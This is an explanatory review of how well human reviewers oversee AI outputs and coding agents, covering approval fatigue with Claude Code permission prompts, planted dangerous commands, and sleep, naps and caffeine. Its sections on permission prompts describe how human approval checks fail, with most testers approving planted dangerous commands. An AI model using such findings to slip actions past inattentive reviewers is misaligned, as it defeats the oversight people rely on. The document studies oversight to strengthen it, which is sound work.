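Reviewers may hope that a second AI will make up for such gaps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help on a related task. In the study, 34 students inspected the written requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. They looked for nine kinds of problem, such as vague pronouns and contradictions. Their scores combined the share of problems they found with the share of their flags that were right.

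Students scored about 8% lower with ChatGPT and took about as long with it as without it. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the study is only weak evidence that ChatGPT lowered scores. It also used models from 2025, and today's models are better. The effect on how people learn to inspect may be a more lasting concern. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between the two sessions, compared with about 7% for those who started with it.

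### Repeated approval prompts

Inattention is a more likely explanation when people must approve an agent's actions one by one. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether to allow most risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

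A high approval rate does not prove that people are missing anything, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of an agent's requests if 97% were harmless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

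Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to measuring a vigilance decrement in AI review. But the decline accounts for few of the misses. If testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and the number missed would have fallen by about 4%, from 910 to 874.

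Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may well have been inattentive and clicked without reading, but after only a few prompts, fatigue was probably not the cause. More likely, they did not expect the prompt to matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People often reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that users engage more when asked about the work itself.

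The test probably differs from real work, since testers had no projects of their own at risk and may have been less careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The published results also omit how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't separate poorer sensitivity from a higher criterion. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was arguing for auto mode.

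Other evidence suggests that people ration their attention deliberately. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save effort if people can recognize dangerous requests at a glance.

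Many developers who carefully review the code their agents write still approve some agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Just over half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly less than the 67% among other developers. Awareness of the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

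People may miss errors partly because approving an agent's actions competes with the work they are trying to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. This fits the theory that attention drifts when people have something better to do. They recommend rotating staff and training them to recognise fatigue, but offer no new data on whether either would help people catch more errors.

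In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users now see fewer approval prompts, and they go back to approving actions themselves only if auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The remaining prompts are more likely to matter, so people may take them more seriously.

### What reviewers' own accounts can show

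Many people say that overseeing AI is tiring. Hallsworth recounts that many respondents to the Boston Consulting Group survey mentioned earlier, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, described a "fog" or "buzzing" after intensive work with AI tools, along with headaches and slower decisions. The survey also suggested that productivity may begin to fall once people use four or more AI tools at once. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, even though 83% said that agents had reduced their workload.

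These answers are good evidence of how the work feels, and fatigue matters whether or not it leads to errors. But they are weaker evidence about causes, because people who do a lot of oversight may also have more demanding jobs and might be more tired anyway. Respondents can also be inattentive. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of the 583 responses they received, and discarded 251 because people had finished the survey too quickly.

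Reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of what they have missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had failed to fix a silent defect. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, including how many faulty solutions they had handed in, their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

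People were better at judging whether they had been more thorough than usual. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness, on average, 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. A manager therefore could not use these ratings to tell which of two reviewers is more careful, but might learn something from a reviewer who reports checking less than usual that day.

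The same problem affects research on stimulants and sleep. A reviewer may feel sharper after coffee, but a trial that records only this feeling cannot show whether they would catch more faults.

### Time on task and untested remedies

Five of these studies recorded something about how people changed with time, but none followed reviewers through a working day.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
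|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands refused, early in a session and after 50 or more prompts | Fell from about 17% to about 5% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects fixed in the first and last three tasks | Rose from 28% to 51%, after feedback |
| Oertel and colleagues | Time taken per error found, by order of tasks | No significant difference |
| Khojah and colleagues | Time spent looking at code, by order of files | No clear difference |
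| Broccia and colleagues | Accuracy in two sessions, a week apart | Improved with practice |

Only the first of these results resembles a vigilance decrement. The experiments by Oertel's and Khojah's teams used a few short tasks, so they don't show what happens after hours of review. Broccia's team measured learning from one week to the next, not fatigue within a session.

None of the studies gave reviewers a stimulant, controlled their sleep or tested whether a checklist or notes helped them catch more. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, comes closest to testing offloading. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance for the software to apply. The rules blocked fewer improper actions than either of the others. People had set most of their rules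 to "ask", which returned the decision to them during the run, and they approved most of the improper actions themselves.

A trial of caffeine or sleep in AI review would need to use faults that an attentive person could recognise from the material on the screen. With silent defects like those in the Python tasks, most participants might miss the fault whether they were tired or not, so the trial could find no effect even if caffeine prevented lapses. The trial would also need to count false alarms.

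## Sleep loss, time of day and naps

How often people's attention lapses depends on how long they have been awake and on the time of day. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, attribute these effects to two processes. Sleep pressure rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock, which runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and most weakly in the early morning.

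During the day, sleep pressure builds from the moment of waking, but the body clock's alerting signal also strengthens, so alertness stays fairly steady. At night that signal fades while sleep pressure keeps building. People who stay up to watch an agent's run are therefore working with high sleep pressure and the least alerting signal to offset it.

### Long hours awake and the early morning

Hours awake and time of day normally change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness*, Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 17 young adults who had lived for weeks in a laboratory without clocks or daylight, on a "day" of nearly 43 hours. The body clock can't adjust to a day that long and keeps to its own cycle, so participants took the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) at many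 combinations of hours awake and body-clock time. Eight participants had the equivalent of 8 hours in bed per 24 hours, and the other nine had 5.6.

The table compares the best conditions with the worst. For someone who usually sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., "day" means roughly 1 p.m. to 9 p.m. by the body clock, and "night" means 1 a.m. to 9 a.m.

| Time in bed per 24 hours | Hours awake and body-clock time | Average response time | Felt alertness (0–100) |
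|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2–10 hours, day | 306 ms | 74 |
| 8 hours | 20–28 hours, night | 571 ms | 42 |
| 5.6 hours | 2–10 hours, day | 297 ms | 83 |
| 5.6 hours | 20–28 hours, night | 2,614 ms | 29 |

In good conditions, people who were short of sleep responded as fast as the better-rested group. In bad conditions, they took almost nine times as long as in good ones, while the better-rested group took almost twice as long. A reviewer with a sleep debt, the impairment that builds up over successive short nights, might therefore do well on an afternoon shift and very badly at four in the morning. The groups were small and individual results varied enormously, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

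Individual responses can differ widely from the 2.6-second average, because sleepy people tend to alternate between fairly normal responses and long gaps. One explanation is that the drive to sleep repeatedly interrupts the effort to stay awake, sometimes causing a microsleep, an involuntary sleep of a few seconds that the person often doesn't notice. Bermudez and colleagues found that response times became more variable as they slowed, and that this relationship was almost the same in both groups.

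This unevenness would make a sleepy reviewer hard to spot. They might judge nine agent actions correctly and approve the tenth without taking it in. A supervisor who checked two or three of their decisions could easily find nothing wrong.

Van Dongen and Dinges describe an experiment in which 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours and took the PVT every two hours. Lapses were rare on the first day and increased each day after. They were always more common at night than by day, and even the fastest tenth of responses slowed in the same pattern. After two nights with seven hours in bed, the men were almost back to normal.

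### Weeks of short nights

Many reviewers sleep for only six hours a night. Van Dongen and Dinges also report on 34 healthy adults who spent two weeks in a laboratory with four, six or eight hours in bed each night. Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group, who slept for about seven hours. In the other two groups, lapses kept increasing throughout the two weeks. By the end, people with four hours in bed had nearly as many lapses as the men in the 88-hour experiment had during the daytime.

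A statistical model of these results suggests that lapses rise almost in proportion to the total time a person spends awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone awake for 18 hours a day would accumulate about 30 excess hours in two weeks.

Recovery was slower than after the 88 hours awake. Two nights with eight hours in bed removed many of the extra lapses, but apparently not all. Van Dongen and Dinges caution that a few especially vulnerable people may account for the remaining difference.

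A weekend of longer sleep may also fail to protect vigilance when short nights resume. Lo, Ang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, studied 57 adolescents aged 15 to 19 at a boarding school. They spent either 5 or 6.5 hours in bed for five nights, then nine hours for two nights, then returned to their short schedule for three nights. In the first week, lapses per test rose by about 1.8 a day in both groups. In the second, they rose by 4.8 a day in the 5-hour group and 1.9 in the 6.5-hour group.

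Only the 5-hour group declined faster in the second week, but the 6.5-hour group also got worse in both weeks, so 6.5 hours was not enough either. Adolescents need more sleep than adults (the recommended minimum is eight hours), so these thresholds may not apply to working reviewers.

Practice can hide this kind of decline. The adults in the two-week experiment also did a series of additions and subtractions. Those with eight hours in bed improved steadily, while those with four hours barely improved until they had caught up on some sleep. Without the eight-hour group for comparison, the four-hour group's scores would have made short nights look harmless. Similarly, if new reviewers of AI outputs keep a level hit rate over their first month, practice may be offsetting the effects of lost sleep, and a manager could not tell from the hit rate alone.

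### Feeling alert and being alert

In the two-week experiment, participants reported feeling sleepier after the first few short nights, but their ratings then rose only slightly while their lapses continued to increase. The ratings did not clearly differ between people with four hours in bed and people with six.

Bermudez and colleagues saw a similar mismatch even in the group with enough time in bed. Between the first and third weeks, that group's average response time rose from 322 to 593 milliseconds, but its self-rated alertness barely changed, from 65 to 63. The PVT showed participants their response time after every signal. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so they may judge themselves even less accurately.

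How alert people felt predicted their performance better than body-clock time, hours awake or accumulated sleep loss did alone. It was still a weak predictor by itself, and adding the other three improved the prediction. An organisation that also knows when a shift starts and how many nights someone has worked could therefore judge the risk better than by asking "are you tired?" alone. Reviewers are probably right when they say they are tired, but may be wrong when they say they aren't after a week of short nights.

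People also differ greatly in how badly sleep loss affects them, and this difference seems to be lasting. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, cite an experiment in which people went without sleep twice. Each person's drop in felt vigour the first time correlated at 0.95 with their drop the second time. Felt vigour is not a measure of performance, but other studies of adults have found that vulnerability on attention tests is stable too.

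Testing people while they are rested gives only a rough idea of who is vulnerable to sleep loss. The adolescents with more lapses at the start deteriorated faster in the first week, but their rate of decline increased less from the first week to the second. A single test would therefore not have reliably ranked people on both the initial decline and its later acceleration.

### Which tasks suffer most

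Sleep loss impairs some kinds of mental work more than others. Stepan (2019), in *Testing the Role of Vigilant Attention as a Mediating Process*, cites Lim and Dinges's 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies of people who had been awake for up to 48 hours. The table gives the size of the impairment as a standardized mean difference (SMD).

| Type of test | Impairment (SMD) |
|---|---|
| Simple attention, lapses | 0.76 |
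| Simple attention, speed | 0.73 |
| Working memory, accuracy | 0.56 |
| Complex attention, accuracy | 0.48 |
| Short-term memory, recall | 0.38 |
| Reasoning, accuracy | 0.13 |

An SMD of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen rested person would have fewer lapses than a randomly chosen sleep-deprived one about 70% of the time. The rested person would reason more accurately about 54% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected if sleep loss had no effect.

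Later studies found similar results. In *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, which used very short smartphone tests, a night awake impaired simple attention more than the other abilities tested. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reports that sleep loss impaired sustained attention more than higher mental functions, and that performance fell no more on harder memory tasks than on easy ones. Its results partly support the theory that simple, monotonous tasks are the most vulnerable to sleep loss because they engage people least.

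On this evidence, a tired reviewer should have more trouble watching a scrolling log than judging whether a database change is dangerous. But reviewers can only assess changes they notice. Many reviews also require remembering earlier instructions, and sleep loss impairs working memory much more than reasoning. The small estimated effect on reasoning is somewhat uncertain, because the studies averaged only 21 participants and some reasoning puzzles work only once per person, so researchers can't always compare people with their own rested scores.

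### Losing one's place after a night awake

Stepan used placekeeping, the ability to keep one's place in a sequence of steps, to test whether lapses of attention explain all the other errors people make after a night without sleep. If they do, anything that prevents lapses should prevent those errors too.

In the placekeeping task, UNRAVEL, each of the seven letters stands for a different two-choice question about what is on the screen. Participants answer the questions in the order of the letters and return to U after L. They have to remember which question comes next because the screen doesn't show it. Every so often, a typing task interrupts them for about 20 seconds, and they must then resume where they left off. Each question has its own pair of answer keys, so each keypress shows which step the participant thought they were on.

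In the first experiment, 138 students did UNRAVEL and the PVT in the evening and again the next morning. In between, 61 slept at home and 77 stayed awake in the laboratory. Lapses per test rose from 4.4 to 14.7 among the students who stayed awake and from 5.5 to 8.1 among those who slept. After an interruption, the sleep-deprived students chose the wrong step 29% of the time in the morning, up from 15% the evening before, while the rested students stayed at 14%. On uninterrupted steps, the error rate rose from 3% to 9% in the sleep-deprived group and fell from 3% to 1% in the rested group.

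Students with more lapses also made more placekeeping errors, but lapses accounted for only part of the difference between the groups. When Stepan adjusted for lapses, the estimated effect of sleep loss shrank by about 28% for errors after an interruption and by about 35% for other errors, but remained statistically significant. In a second experiment with 254 students, lapses again did not fully explain the errors.

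Lapses may contribute more than these percentages indicate. The PVT, a ten-minute button-pressing task, is a noisy measure of a person's attention during a different task, so adjusting for PVT performance removes only part of attention's influence. Stepan acknowledges that the PVT may also miss some relevant kinds of attention. However, a third experiment provides separate evidence on the role of lapses, because caffeine reduced them but did little for most people's placekeeping.

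Part of the rise in errors came from people who more or less stopped doing the task properly. Sixteen of the 77 sleep-deprived students fell below an accuracy standard they had met the evening before, while none of the rested students did. It isn't clear whether they could no longer meet the standard or no longer cared. When Stepan left such people out of a later experiment, errors after interruptions rose from 15% to 21%, a smaller but still clear increase.

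In an earlier experiment by Stepan and colleagues, sleep-deprived students also made more errors after interruptions as the morning session went on, but rested students did not. A bad night's sleep could therefore make each interruption riskier for the hypothetical auditor who loses their place at line 650 of a log, especially late in the session. Coffee might keep the auditor reading without helping them return to the right line.

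### Naps and the minutes after waking

Long naps help people who have to stay up. In the 88-hour experiment, another 13 men could sleep for two hours every twelve hours, once in the afternoon and once at night. Their lapses still increased over the three days, but far less than those of the men who never slept. Stepan also cites experiments in which naps of two to four hours improved simple reaction times for as long as 14 to 20 hours afterwards.

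Short naps are easier to fit into a shift, but the evidence for them is weaker. In Stepan's fourth experiment, 178 students stayed up and had 30 minutes, 60 minutes or no time to nap, starting between 4 and 6 a.m. The two nap groups slept for an average of 26 and 52 minutes. In the morning, all three groups had about the same number of lapses and the same rate of placekeeping errors.

A small benefit from napping is still possible. Between evening and morning, lapses rose by an average of 7.1 in the 60-minute group and 8.5 in the group without a nap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who got more deep sleep during their nap had fewer lapses, and those who slept longer made fewer errors after interruptions. But these are correlations within the nap groups, and people who sleep well in a laboratory may differ in other ways.

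Eleven of the 59 students who had a 30-minute nap failed to meet the accuracy standard in the morning, compared with four of the 54 who had no nap and two of the 65 who napped for an hour. The higher failure rate after the 30-minute nap may be chance, because few students failed and there was no similar harm from the longer nap.

Other researchers have had mixed results with short naps. A 2026 review, *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, describes one study in which a 30-minute nap during a night awake improved reaction time, and another in which an hour's nap changed brain responses without clearly improving performance immediately. Regular naps may work better than a single emergency nap. In *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, people who slept too little but regularly napped in the early or middle afternoon had fewer failures of attention the next morning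 than those who did not nap, though the napping group had only nine members.

People also perform poorly for a while after waking from a nap. This effect, called sleep inertia, can take an hour or two to wear off and is worse in people who are short of sleep and during the body's night. Waking from deep sleep produces more inertia than waking from other stages, according to *From macro to micro*, a review of research on deep sleep. In the longer nap, Stepan's students spent about 30 of their 52 minutes of sleep in deep sleep. Naps of about ten minutes may avoid noticeable inertia, but a reviewer can't expect them to help as much as a two-hour nap.

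Caffeine prevented sleep inertia in the 88-hour experiment. Fifteen more men followed the same nap schedule but took caffeine every hour they were awake, about as much as in a quarter of a cup of coffee. The comparison group took a placebo, and their lapses rose from 8.5 per test before a nap to 14.3 just after waking, then fell to 9.1 later. The caffeine group had 8.4, 7.5 and 8.1 lapses per test at the same points.

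At other times the two groups did equally well, and both got worse over the three days. So caffeine removed the grogginess but did not make up for the lost sleep. It also made the men take almost ten minutes longer to fall asleep for their naps, which would be nearly a third of a half-hour break.

Sleep inertia could be a particular problem for people who approve an agent's actions while on call. Someone woken at 3 a.m. by an urgent request has to decide when they are close to their least alert. If the action can wait half an hour, waiting may be safer.

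### Radiologists by hour and shift

Radiologists provide the closest field evidence, because they inspect large numbers of mostly normal images around the clock. Researchers often measure radiologists' errors by counting major discrepancies, cases in which a second reading differs from the first in a way that could affect the patient.

Errors become more common late in a shift. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025), a review, reports that radiologists' errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study in which ten trainees read 8,062 images while working more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies affected 2% of reports in the last two hours and 1% before that. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations linked longer shifts and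 heavier workloads to more discrepancies.

These periods are much longer than the two-hour mammography sessions in which English experts kept detecting cancers just as well. A reviewer of AI outputs could plausibly stay reliable through a long morning and still become unreliable in the tenth hour of work. However, radiologists were not randomly assigned to long shifts, and hospitals may run long shifts where they are already short of staff.

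In a small experiment, twelve radiologists looked for fractures in 20 bone X-rays after a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour night shift. Their accuracy score was 0.926 after the day shift and 0.806 after the night shift, even though they spent longer on each case after the night shift (36 seconds instead of 25).

In ordinary practice, the difference between day and night is much smaller. For X-rays, ultrasound and standard CT scans, Aquino and colleagues report major discrepancies in 0.13% of daytime readings and 0.14% of overnight ones, or one extra per 10,000. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The overnight rate was about 50% higher than the daytime rate, but this was only eight extra discrepancies per 10,000 readings. Radiologists at work can ask a colleague or consult a reference, which may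 prevent some errors. The figures also include only discrepancies that the second reader noticed.

Some studies have found no increase in errors at night. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, examined 8,338 emergency reports that junior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital wrote and senior colleagues then checked. The seniors made significant corrections to 25.1% of daytime reports and 21.9% of night-time ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Corrections became less common in the second half of both shifts.

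| Part of shift | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 8 a.m. to 11 a.m. | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day, 11 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. | 10.3 | 19.0% |

The Shanghai team attributes the low rate after 2 a.m. partly to the lighter workload, which fell to about one report every six minutes. Workload can't explain why juniors did better in the first half of the night than in the first part of the day, when they were equally busy. The hospital gives radiologists at least 24 hours' rest before a night shift but not before a day shift, which may have helped. The body clock may have helped too, since it promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening.

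In *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents*, Flink, Hobohm and colleagues (2024) gave 23 trainees in Cincinnati six short mental tests after day shifts and after night shifts. The trainees did worse on two of the tests after night shifts, one of quick responses and one of reasoning. But their night shifts were two and a half hours longer, and they read more than twice as many imaging studies per hour as on day shifts, so the results can't separate the effect of working at night from the effect of working longer and harder.

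Radiologists sometimes do well at night even without a lighter workload. Aquino and colleagues describe a study by Sammer and colleagues of children's radiologists, whose peers flagged learning opportunities least often in reports from between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and most often in those from between 5 and 10 p.m. Overnight was also when each radiologist read the most images per hour. Some hospitals have dedicated night teams, and people who choose such work may tolerate it better than day workers on an occasional night shift. Evening types, who are naturally more alert late in the day, report adapting to nights more easily.

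Another weakness of the Shanghai figures is that the senior radiologists checked reports during their own shifts, so at 5 a.m. they may have been as tired as the juniors. If they overlooked more errors then, the correction rate could fall even if the juniors were making more mistakes. An organisation whose night staff check one another's reviews of AI outputs would face the same problem unless it used planted faults to measure their accuracy.

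## Caffeine

Caffeine is the stimulant people most often use to stay alert, and it helps most with the simplest part of a reviewer's job. People who are short of sleep respond faster and notice more signals after taking it. It does much less to prevent errors from losing one's place or reasoning badly. Some of the benefit regular coffee drinkers feel may be relief from withdrawal.

### How caffeine works

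Sleep pressure comes partly from adenosine, a substance that builds up in the brain while a person is awake. Adenosine attaches to receptors on nerve cells and reduces the release of chemical messengers that promote alertness, such as dopamine and noradrenaline. Caffeine occupies the same receptors without having this effect, leaving fewer available to adenosine. The adenosine remains, though, and the person still needs sleep.

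The amount of caffeine in the blood peaks between 15 and 120 minutes after a person takes it, according to *A Systematic Review of the Effect of Dietary Supplements on Cognitive Performance*. Chmiel, Malinowska and Kurpas (2026), in *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1*, give a half-life of about 3 to 7 hours for a typical adult, meaning that the body clears half of the caffeine in that time. Smoking, pregnancy and oral contraceptives can all change the rate. If we ignore the time it takes to absorb the drug:

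caffeine left = dose × ½^(hours elapsed ÷ half-life)

If caffeine's half-life is 5 hours, a 200 mg dose falls to 200 × ½² = 50 mg after 10 hours. About 20 mg would remain if the half-life were 3 hours, and about 74 mg if it were 7 hours. Two reviewers who drink the same coffee at 2 p.m. could therefore have very different amounts in their blood at midnight, and the one with more may have trouble falling asleep.

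### Soldiers without sleep

Much of the research on caffeine in very tired people comes from the armed forces. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven placebo-controlled trials, mostly of soldiers and special forces trainees who had slept too little or not at all. Single doses ranged from 100 to 400 mg, and in some trials participants took several doses during the night.

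| Type of test | Benefit of caffeine (SMD) | 95% confidence interval | Chance that a random person on caffeine outscores one on a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance and response | 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.96 | 70% |
| Complex cognition | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.93 | 65% |
| Military tasks | 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.71 | 62% |

Caffeine improves vigilance about as much as sleep loss impaired simple attention in Lim and Dinges's meta-analysis, where the SMD for lapses was 0.76. The two figures come from different people, tests and amounts of sleep loss, so they are not enough to conclude that caffeine cancels out a night awake.

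Wang and colleagues rated only one trial as having a low risk of bias, five as raising some concerns and one as high risk. Common problems were missing data and too little detail about how researchers assigned people to groups. Wang and colleagues counted 181 participants across the trials, only five of them women. Many participants were in special forces or training to join them, and such people may cope with lost sleep unusually well.

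Two of the seven trials also appear to be the same experiment. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* (Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues, 2014) and a 2007 paper by McLellan's team both describe 20 special forces soldiers of the same average age who took the same doses at the same hours. Kamimori and colleagues mention that they had already published some of their results. The meta-analysis also seems to count several test results from the same people as if they were independent. The benefit is probably real, but the confidence intervals are likely too narrow.

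In the military tasks, caffeine mainly made people faster. After 22 hours awake, for example, soldiers who took it aimed and fired about as quickly as when rested, but their shooting was no more precise than on a placebo.

*Effect of caffeine on physiological sleep tendency and ability to sustain wakefulness* reports that a dose equal to about two to four cups of coffee reduced sleepiness on objective measures, but participants did not consistently report feeling more alert. Coffee may therefore make a reviewer working at night less likely to doze off, even if they feel no different.

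### Three nights on watch

Kamimori's team ran an experiment that included a task that resembles watching an agent's run live. Twenty soldiers stayed awake for three nights and could sleep for a few hours during the day. Half of them chewed gum containing 200 mg of caffeine four times a night, at 9:45 p.m., 1 a.m., 3:45 a.m. and 7 a.m. The others chewed placebo gum, and neither the soldiers nor the experimenters knew who had which.

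Twice each night, the soldiers sat or lay still for two hours and watched a lit building almost 200 metres away. An event lasting about five seconds occurred there once in every 20-minute period. Soldiers earned one point each for recording the time, the place and what they saw, up to 18 points per watch. The caffeine group averaged 10.8 points and the placebo group 6.1. The soldiers also wore a wrist device that vibrated about every 15 minutes. The caffeine group responded to 7.6 of these signals per watch, and the placebo group to 4.8.

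The most likely reason is that the caffeine group was awake for longer. Soldiers on the placebo estimated that they slept for 62 minutes of each two-hour watch, while those on caffeine estimated 20 minutes. By these estimates, both groups earned about 6.4 points per hour awake. The estimates are rough, since people don't know exactly when they fall asleep, but they suggest that caffeine kept the soldiers awake without making them much better observers while awake.

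Caffeine also improved speed on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) from about 1 a.m. on, but the groups had similar numbers of lapses. This version of the test lasted only about five minutes, and most people can probably rouse themselves for that long. It is much harder to stay awake while lying still and watching a building for two hours at night.

The soldiers also judged whether short statements correctly described the order of two symbols. Those on caffeine took 1.9 seconds per correct answer, compared with 2.5 for the placebo group, but got an average of 30 of the 32 statements right, compared with 31. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant overall, though not in any single session. In a shooting exercise late each evening, caffeine did not affect how well soldiers told hostages from terrorists.

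Soldiers on caffeine slept less during the daytime rest periods, averaging 65 minutes compared with 115 on the placebo. They still did better on the following nights, but the experiment ended after three nights, so we don't know how long the benefit would have lasted.

In *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers*, soldiers on another military exercise chose how much caffeine to take over 96 hours. Those who took more responded slightly faster on the PVT and pressed the button too early less often. Because the soldiers chose their own intake, those who took more may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

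### Rested people

Caffeine can also help rested people with long, dull tasks, but the results are less consistent. In a 1994 experiment by Fine and colleagues, rested men detected more targets in a two-hour visual vigilance test after 200 mg of caffeine than after a placebo. In another visual vigilance experiment, with 24 students, neither 195 mg nor 325 mg made a significant difference.

*Effects of caffeine intake and exercise intensity on executive and arousal vigilance* (Sanchis, Blasco and colleagues, 2020) examines which kind of vigilance caffeine improves. Arousal vigilance is the ability to keep responding quickly to something obvious, as in the PVT. Executive vigilance is the ability to keep detecting a rare event among similar ones and respond to it differently, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

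The participants were 24 young men who consumed little or no caffeine. Each did an attention task six times while cycling: twice after 5 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight (about 370 mg for the average participant), twice after a placebo and twice after taking nothing. On most trials, they reported which way an arrow pointed. Sometimes the arrow was slightly out of line and they had to press a different button, which measured executive vigilance. At other times a counter started running and they had to stop it as fast as possible, which measured arousal vigilance.

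The men stopped the counter in 402 milliseconds on average with caffeine, compared with 416 on the placebo. But caffeine had no detectable effect on how well they distinguished displaced arrows from normal ones, or on how readily they reported displaced ones. Over the half-hour session, they became worse at telling the arrows apart and more reluctant to report a displaced one, with or without caffeine. If the same is true of AI review, coffee might help a rested reviewer react faster to a problem without making them better at recognising one.

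However, the men were cycling throughout, and exercise is itself stimulating, so caffeine may have added less than it would for someone at a desk. Sanchis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 100 mg of caffeine improved sensitivity during two and a half hours of cycling and made people more ready to respond. Caffeine may therefore improve executive vigilance, but this evidence doesn't establish that it does.

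Recordings of brain activity also suggest that caffeine affects some stages of a decision more than others. Chmiel and colleagues reviewed 63 experiments that measured the brain's electrical responses to sights and sounds. Caffeine often made a response associated with evaluating a target come earlier, but in many of the experiments it changed the earliest sensory responses little. It often did not strengthen the evaluation response in rested people, though it sometimes restored the response's strength in tired people. This fits with caffeine's larger benefits in people short of sleep, although the experiments varied too much for a precise estimate.

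### Whether caffeine only relieves withdrawal

Regular users who go without caffeine overnight can become tired, irritable and slow to respond. Participants in most trials are asked to abstain before testing, so an apparent benefit may only be relief from withdrawal. If a coffee drinker normally responds in 280 milliseconds, slows to 300 after a night without caffeine, and returns to 280 after a dose, the trial would record a 20-millisecond improvement even though the drinker was no faster than usual. James and Rogers argued in 2005 that this reversal of withdrawal is the most plausible explanation for caffeine's effects on performance and mood.

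Many caffeine studies don't separate the drug's own effects from relief of withdrawal. According to *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1*, only six of the 63 experiments on brain responses examined withdrawal directly. *Caffeine withdrawal, sleepiness, and driving performance* (2011) notes that driving studies tested habitual users who had gone without caffeine since the evening before, and concludes that the improvements probably came from relief of withdrawal.

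*Faster but not smarter* (Rogers, Heatherley and colleagues, 2013) tested the objection by comparing 212 medium or high consumers of caffeine with 157 people who consumed little or none. Participants took tests after a night without caffeine and again after some of them had received a dose. Caffeine improved physical speed, but the paper concludes that regular users become tolerant to its effect on sleepiness, so frequent use leaves them no more alert or mentally capable than they would otherwise be.

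Pitsikas, Nguyen and Blokland (2026), in *Should Coffee Consumers Not Have Their Habitual Morning Coffee*, tested 30 regular coffee drinkers once after their usual morning coffee and once after a night and morning without any. Choosing between two buttons took them 168 milliseconds with coffee and 195 without. They were also slower on the other reaction-time tests without coffee, but their accuracy, memory and ability to ignore distracting information did not detectably change.

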